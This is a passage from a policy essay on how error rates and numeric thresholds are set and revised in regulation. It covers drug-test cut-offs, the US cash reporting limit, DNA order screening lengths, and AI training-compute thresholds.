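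A provider that follows the codes counts as meeting the related duties in the Act, although it may meet them in another way. This gives the word "suitable" some legal force, but two providers with very different error rates can both comply. Ofcom can challenge a provider's reasons and records more easily than it can argue that a particular level of recall is too low.

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed wider use of proactive technology, which includes classifiers that look for harmful material with no fingerprint on any list. Under the proposals, providers would assess whether suitable technology was accurate, effective and free from bias. Choosing a balance is harder for these classifiers than for fingerprint matching, because testing them requires examples of harm that nobody has yet catalogued. Tests of fingerprint matching can start with known images and altered copies of them.

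### Error figures under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from small ones, to publish reports on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. The article does not set a maximum error rate or specify which error rate companies should report.

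That choice can change the figure greatly. In the running example, where prevalence is 1 in 1,000, the system flags 1,899 items a day. Every figure below describes that day. The last figure assumes that a tenth of the wrongly flagged users appeal, all of them win, and nobody else does.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 1,099 of 1,000,000 | 0.11% |
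| Share of harmless items flagged | 999 of 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Share of harmful items missed | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 999 of 1,899 | 53% |
| Share of flags reversed on appeal | about 100 of 1,899 | 5% |

By the first measure, a system that never flagged anything would look slightly better, because it would be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

Police figures for live facial recognition show the same effect. POST, the British Parliament's research office, reports that 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false. That is 0.5% of alerts, but POST also gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the system failed to recognise.

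To compare companies that report the same measure, a reader also needs to know the prevalence of harmful posts, which affects precision, and whether each company checked flagged posts, appeals or a random sample. In the smaller EU languages, a random sample may contain too few harmful posts to give a reliable figure.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification published in 2022, could make such reports easier to read. It describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, including with measures calculated from a confusion matrix, the table that counts correct and incorrect decisions for each class, but it does not set a required level of performance. If a platform published the four counts in that table, the date, the definition of harm and the sampling method, outsiders could calculate most of the rates above. To compare platforms, they would still have to judge whether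 the samples were similar.

### Arguments for and against a fixed rate

The main argument for a fixed error rate is that outsiders can check it and the operator can't quietly relax it. A limit on false positives for every group, like the one in the American login rule, would have prevented the police from returning to a setting that exceeded the limit. They would have had to keep the stricter cut-off, replace the algorithm or ask publicly for an exception.

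Police chiefs could answer that such a limit protects people in the database at the expense of crime victims. Their documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". A standard could address this by also setting a minimum recall, but an old algorithm might be unable to meet both requirements at any cut-off, which would be useful to know before buying it. The software police use dates from 2020, and its vendor says later versions are more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

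Another objection is that fixed limits go out of date. The American limit on false matches stayed at 1 in 1,000 for eight years while the technology improved. An outdated limit may be acceptable for logins, because an organisation can choose a stricter setting than the standard requires. It is harder to accept where attackers change their methods every week. A recall requirement that was demanding when a regulator chose the test attacks could be easy to meet, and almost meaningless, by the time the rule took effect.

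The most serious objection for content classifiers is that they lack a stable reference population. Whether a post counts as abuse depends on a policy, unlike whether two photographs show the same person. A regulator could still set a false-positive rate for harmless traffic, which is much easier to sample than attacks, but it would have to decide whose traffic to use. If it published a standard test set, developers would tune their systems to it, and the rate on real users' traffic could drift away from the certified one, as it did for the jailbreak detectors calibrated on curated prompts.

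A procedural rule doesn't set one number for every service and kind of harm, and it lets a company respond to a new attack without waiting for the law to change. Its weakness is that the company checks its own compliance, and may not do the checks at all. British police forces, for example, are supposed to audit 1% of their facial recognition searches. According to figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, only two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none.

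Defenders of procedural rules can rightly reply that this is a failure of enforcement, and that a fixed error rate would also achieve little if nobody tested for it. But an outside laboratory can test a fixed rate without the company's records, which are needed to check whether the company chose its balance sensibly.

The American guidelines combine the two designs. They set fixed error rates and also define a category of "restricted" login methods, which organisations may use only if they assess the risk, tell users about it, offer an alternative and plan for the method's withdrawal. At present the only restricted method is sending codes by text message or phone call. A similar rule for safety classifiers could let operators choose their own cut-offs but require them to report the chosen error rates for each group and notify the regulator before relaxing a cut-off. Under such a rule, the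 ICO would have heard about the police reversal in 2024 instead of learning about the bias a year later.

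## Numeric triggers in law and how they are revised

The American login standard limits how often a biometric system may make mistakes, and each vendor chooses a cut-off that meets the limit. Some laws specify the cut-off themselves. American banks, for example, must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Such a trigger is a classifier with a single variable. Lawmakers cannot observe the harm they care about, so they choose something measurable that tends to accompany it and impose a duty when it crosses a set value.

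| Trigger | Quantity measured | Number | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal drug tests | Morphine or codeine in urine | 300 ng/mL until 1998, then 2,000 | Heroin use |
| US cash reports | A customer's cash transactions in one day | More than $10,000 | Possible financial crime |
| US guidance on DNA orders | Length of the sequence | 200 nucleotides, with a planned move to 50 | An order that could matter for biosecurity |
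| AI laws | Arithmetic operations used in training | 10^25 in the EU, 10^26 in California | Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm |

Numeric triggers in law become less effective over time for the same reasons a classifier's threshold does. Rising prices push ordinary transactions over a limit meant for unusual ones. Drug users switch to a drug that the test can't detect. People also arrange their affairs to stay on the side of a limit that benefits them, as the theory of strategic classification predicts. An operator can recalibrate a classifier in an afternoon, but a legislature may take decades to change a legal trigger, so the procedure for revising it can matter as much as the number first chosen.

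### Opiates in urine

When the US government set up drug testing for its employees, it copied the armed forces' opiate cut-off. A laboratory reported a sample as positive if it contained at least 300 nanograms of morphine or codeine per millilitre (ng/mL). The low cut-off gave the best chance of finding anyone who might have used heroin, according to *Changes to the Testing Cutoff Levels for Opiates* (1995), a proposal from SAMHSA, the agency that writes the testing rules. But people who had taken prescribed codeine or eaten ordinary amounts of poppy seeds also tested positive.

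A doctor, known as a medical review officer, checked whether the employee had a legitimate explanation for a positive laboratory result before a final decision was made. SAMHSA collected results from three groups of these doctors for January 1992 to March 1993 and found that they had overturned 87% of opiate positives. Some of those employees may still have used heroin, because "no clinical evidence of heroin use" was one of the accepted reasons for overturning a result.

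SAMHSA also examined about 1.1 million samples from five laboratories. Counting the same samples at the old and proposed cut-offs gives:

| | 300 ng/mL | 2,000 ng/mL |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for morphine or codeine | 7,294 | 1,363 |
| Share of all samples | 0.66% | 0.12% |

The higher cut-off would have removed 81% of the positives. This figure is a projection from old samples, so it can't show whether employees behaved differently after the change.

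The effect on recall was much less certain. The laboratories had tested 848 of the positive samples for 6-acetylmorphine (6-AM), which the body produces only from heroin. They found it in 16 samples, 14 of which had morphine levels above 2,000 ng/mL. The new cut-off would have kept 88% of these proven heroin cases, but with only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 98%. The estimate also leaves out many heroin users, because 6-AM is detectable for only a few hours.

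SAMHSA's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (1997) adopted the 2,000 ng/mL cut-off and added a 6-acetylmorphine (6-AM) test for samples with more morphine than that. Five of the 22 commenters objected that the programme would miss people who misused prescription opiates. SAMHSA accepted missing a few of them in order to avoid many false alarms.

The change was slow even though the evidence was strong. The armed forces had raised their cut-offs in April 1994. SAMHSA planned to follow in May 1998 and then moved the date to 1 December, according to its *Federal Register Notice Changing the Opiate Testing Cutoff Concentrations*. By then, the data behind the decision were more than five years old. The delay was partly due to manufacturers having to reformulate their test kits and have them cleared.

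Two commenters in the 1990s had also asked for a confirmatory cut-off of 4,000 ng/mL for morphine, to match the armed forces. SAMHSA refused, but adopted that figure 25 years later in its *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023). It also stopped requiring clinical evidence of illegal opioid use before a doctor could uphold certain positive test results. The higher cut-off therefore replaced part of what had been a doctor's judgement.

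The 2023 guidelines also changed the revision procedure. SAMHSA now publishes the cut-offs in a separate notice each year, so it can change a cut-off without rewriting the guidelines. It consults laboratories, doctors and other agencies, and takes public comments through an advisory board. Eight commenters had objected to losing the usual comment period. Twice a year, review officers must also report every federal employee's positive result that they overturn, and explain why. In the 1990s, SAMHSA had to make a special request for this information.

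Soon after the new procedure was introduced, drug use changed in a way that no opiate cut-off could address. SAMHSA had considered testing for fentanyl in 2015, but dealers then mostly sold it mixed with heroin, so the 6-AM test would usually detect its users. Later, more people took fentanyl on its own. SAMHSA's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2025) added fentanyl to the tests from July 2025, about 20 months after the agency proposed the change. Of the 118 commenters, 115 supported the addition.

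SAMHSA had also proposed to stop testing for MDMA (ecstasy) because at most 0.002% of samples were positive. Four commenters replied that use might rise if testing stopped. A low positive rate can mean that a test is unnecessary or that it deters use, and the rate alone doesn't show which. SAMHSA kept the test while it studied the question further.

The cut-offs in SAMHSA's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026) are unchanged from the previous year. The guidelines require a separate initial test for 6-AM, a heroin metabolite, with a cut-off of 10 ng/mL, so a recent heroin user can test positive even with little morphine in the sample. This fixes a weakness of the 1998 rule, under which laboratories tested for 6-AM only after finding a high level of morphine.

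A change to a legal threshold doesn't automatically apply everywhere the threshold is used. According to *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs*, a notice about the 2025 changes from the testing company WFQA, the Department of Transportation must make its own rules before it can use the new cut-offs, and it had not yet adopted the 4,000 ng/mL figure for morphine. A lorry driver with 3,000 ng/mL could therefore test positive at a laboratory that would report the same level as negative for a federal office worker.

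### Cash above $10,000

The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The reports are supposed to give investigators useful information about large movements of cash. In the early 1970s, $10,000 was more than a typical household's annual income, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*

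GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. A $10,000 limit in 2023 was therefore as strict as a limit of about $1,370 would have been in 1972. Inflation had lowered the limit by 86% in real terms, although no one had decided to lower it.

Banks and other businesses filed about 9 million reports in 1992, and more than half were for $20,000 or less, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993). The number of reports made analysis difficult and expensive, and GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that it could fall substantially without harming law enforcement. Instead it rose, and banks filed more than 15 million reports in 2006, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008).

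In December 2024, GAO found that the number of reports had grown by about 62% since the 2002 fiscal year and that investigators had used only a small portion of them. A limit adjusted for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90%. GAO also cites an analysis by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which found that even doubling the limit to $20,000 would have cut the number by 65% in 2018.

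These figures measure how much paperwork a higher limit would save, but not how many investigations it would harm. An investigator may need a report years after it is filed, so an unused report is not the same as a false positive. The share of useful reports could also be different among those a higher limit would remove than among all reports. GAO found mixed views among the people affected.

Banks can also exempt some customers from the reports, which removes predictable false alarms without changing the limit. Businesses accounted for more than 90% of reports in 1992, so exempting shops that deposit large takings every week could save a lot of work. But even with the exemptions, 15 million reports were filed in 2006, and GAO recommended using the exemptions more widely.

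Because the limit is public, people also know how much cash they can deposit without a report. Congress responded in 1986 by making structuring, which is splitting up transactions to avoid a report, a crime even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

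The offence protects the trigger by punishing people who change their deposits to avoid it. Guilt therefore depends on intent, which the trigger can't measure. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 because the till held that much has done nothing wrong, while one who keeps back $2,000 of honest takings to stay below the trigger has committed a crime. Banks therefore also file suspicious activity reports, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more, based on their judgement of the customer as well as the amount.

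A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), would raise the cash limit to $30,000 and then adjust it for consumer prices every five years, rounding to the nearest $500. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026), published by a bankers' association that supports the bill. The committee sent it to the full House in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) proposes the same increase, according to the Senate Banking Committee's summary (2025).

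The limit was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher limits that also depended on how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Such a rule could spare established businesses, but it would also make long-standing accounts more valuable to criminals.

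A limit of $30,000 would restore only about 41% of the original value in 2023 prices. If prices rose by 3% a year, the new limit would lose about 14% of its value before each five-yearly adjustment, a small loss compared with that of the past half-century.

The choice of index would make a much bigger difference. Another bill the committee approved links thresholds for bank size to nominal GDP, which grows with output as well as prices. American nominal GDP grew about 22-fold between 1972 and 2023, so the same index would have raised the cash limit to roughly $217,000. Consumer prices suit a limit on individual payments better, but neither index reflects how many honest customers still use cash. If most of them switch to cards, a large cash deposit becomes more unusual even if prices stay the same.

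### The length of a DNA order

Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of sequences that could pose a biosecurity risk. A minimum length for these checks acts as a cut-off below which orders can go unscreened. The US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's executive order on AI led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders.

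Under the framework, the minimum length was to fall from 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to 50 in October 2026. Suppliers were also to look for a wider range of sequences. A group of government agencies was to assess the science before the change, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Announcing the next cut-off more than two years ahead gave suppliers time to prepare and officials a deadline for reviewing the plan.

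Lowering the minimum length at which DNA orders are screened brings more orders into the checks. If a supplier receives 40,000 harmless orders a month, 10,000 of them at least 200 nucleotides long and the rest between 50 and 199, lowering the minimum from 200 to 50 raises the number checked from 10,000 to 40,000. It can also increase the share of checked orders that raise an alarm, because harmless organisms share short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones, and a short match provides less evidence about which organism it came from.

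| Rule | Orders checked | Share flagged | False alarms | Review time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 200 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50 hours |
| Minimum of 50, same share flagged | 40,000 | 1% | 400 | 200 hours |
| Minimum of 50, share doubles | 40,000 | 2% | 800 | 400 hours |

These flag rates are hypothetical, but they show why a regulator can't estimate the rule's burden from the number of nucleotides alone. A better method of comparing sequences could reduce the flagged share, but the number of orders would still be larger. Suppliers and their customers would bear the burden in staff time and delayed research, and would have to weigh it against the added security.

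President Trump's executive order of May 2025 interrupted the plan by telling agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was still unavailable in September 2026, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the government's health-preparedness office. There is therefore no longer a settled rule for the October 2026 date. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* calls the path forward uncertain.

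The proposed number has outlasted the rule that contained it. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a think-tank opinion piece, says several policy proposals share the move from 200 to 50. It also recommends screening across the whole market, since a condition on federal grants doesn't reach privately funded buyers. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter.

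### Arithmetic used to train an AI model

Laws on advanced AI often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. For a typical language model, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. That exceeds the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but not the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53.

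Training compute is attractive as a legal trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. The cost of reaching the threshold keeps small developers out of scope. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million.

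Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

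The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California then used 10^26 in SB 53, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

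### How the proxy weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^24 after two years, well below the European limit. The halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the compute needed could fall by a factor of between three and 28 over two years.

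Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, letting more developers cross the limit, including some whose models are unremarkable by current standards. A fixed number can therefore miss some capable models while covering too many ordinary ones. The cash limit had a simpler problem, because inflation only ever made it stricter.

Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a large one, and the smaller model inherits some of the large one's abilities. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter for each token, and training on them takes 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about 10^24, a tenth of the European limit, even though training the large model took 36 times as much.

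The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute, so a European regulator would include both parts of that total, but the small model would still fall below the limit. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed such models more directly. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

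Training-compute thresholds don't count the computing done when a model is used. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about 100 times as much. The extra reasoning may help it solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same. A training-compute threshold therefore can't show how capable a model will be when a user pays for more reasoning.

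Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute limit. One planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stop just below 10^25 and lose little capability. This matters less in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model that falls below the limit, than under a law that applies only above its limit.

### The dispute over compute limits

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work well. Data quality and training methods affect what a model can do, and its risk also depends on who uses it and for what. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept many of these weaknesses but defend compute as a first filter. They think regulators should use it to identify models that deserve closer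 examination, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Much of the disagreement over compute limits disappears once it is clear what duty the limit triggers. If a false positive leads a company to run extra safety tests, the expense is minor compared with a training run that cost $14 million or more. A false positive would be serious if crossing the limit automatically banned the model. A compute limit is therefore a good way to trigger reporting and testing, but a poor way to establish that a model is dangerous.

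The critics argue more convincingly that a regulator may never notice a capable model below the compute limit. Later improvements will keep producing such models. Lowering the limit would catch some of them, but it would also cover more developers with little money to spare. Testing a model's capabilities directly would give better evidence, but the results would arrive later and a developer might influence the tests. A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must report before training, then use test results to decide what they must do before release. It would also need to test some models below the limit to find what the limit misses, just as a classifier's operator has to label some unflagged items.

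### Comparing the ways to revise a number

The four cases use several procedures, which correct different errors.

| Procedure | Example | What it can correct | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexation | House bill on cash reports | Steady drift that a published index measures | A weaker link between the number and the harm |
| Delegated act | Article 51(3) of the AI Act | A limit that technology has overtaken | Cases that arise before officials act |
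| Scheduled review | Annual drug-testing notice, SB 53 | Any problem the reviewers look for | Problems between reviews, or after a review that nobody acts on |
| Rebuttable presumption | Overturned drug tests, the AI Act's 10^25 limit | Individual false positives | Individual misses |
| Number with discretion | Suspicious activity reports, designation under the AI Act | Individual misses | Cases that officials or banks fail to notice |

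Indexation adjusts a limit without a further decision, so it would have prevented half a century of neglect in the cash rules. It would be much riskier for training compute. If a law had lowered a limit of 10^25 in line with an eight-month halving time, the limit would be about 4.4 × 10^23 after three years. It would be 1.7 × 10^24 with a halving time of 14 months and 6.8 × 10^22 with five months, a 25-fold range from uncertainty in the estimate alone. An index works only if people can measure the drift and agree on its direction.

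Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the limit by delegated act when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts under powers granted in a law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, and it also lets the Commission add other indicators. But Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so the Commission could leave the limit out of date for years.

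A scheduled review keeps a legal threshold up to date only if somebody has to act on the result. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the compute limit, but the legislature would have to pass any change. The department must favour definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify, which will probably make it more likely that the compute limit is kept. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports, but these can't amend the law either.

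Review of the cash rules has stalled, and the House bill would order the Treasury to complete reviews and reports that Congress had already required in a 2020 law. By contrast, the health department that SAMHSA belongs to can both review the drug-testing cut-offs and change them, which makes revision faster but also explains why some commenters wanted a formal chance to object.

Rebuttals protect individuals and also provide evidence about whether a threshold is set correctly. Doctors overturned 87% of opiate positives, which was the best evidence that the 300 ng/mL limit was too low. If most developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations persuaded the Commission that their models posed no systemic risk, that would similarly suggest raising the limit. But rebuttals reveal only false positives, as does labeling only the items a classifier flags, so a regulator that revised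 its threshold only in response to rebuttals would keep relaxing it.

Regulators with discretion can cover cases that a numeric limit misses, but this makes the law somewhat less predictable. A developer can calculate whether it is over California's limit, but one below the European limit can't be sure that it will avoid designation. The Commission's published criteria reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it.

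Every revision also needs a suitable start date. Ten commenters on the 2023 drug-testing rules worried that laboratories would have too little time to adapt, and some proposed a standard period, such as 90 days. SAMHSA preferred to set the period separately for each change. AI training runs can last for months, so a run that starts below the compute limit could finish above a new, lower one. A law that lowers the limit should specify whether it applies to runs already under way and to models already on sale.
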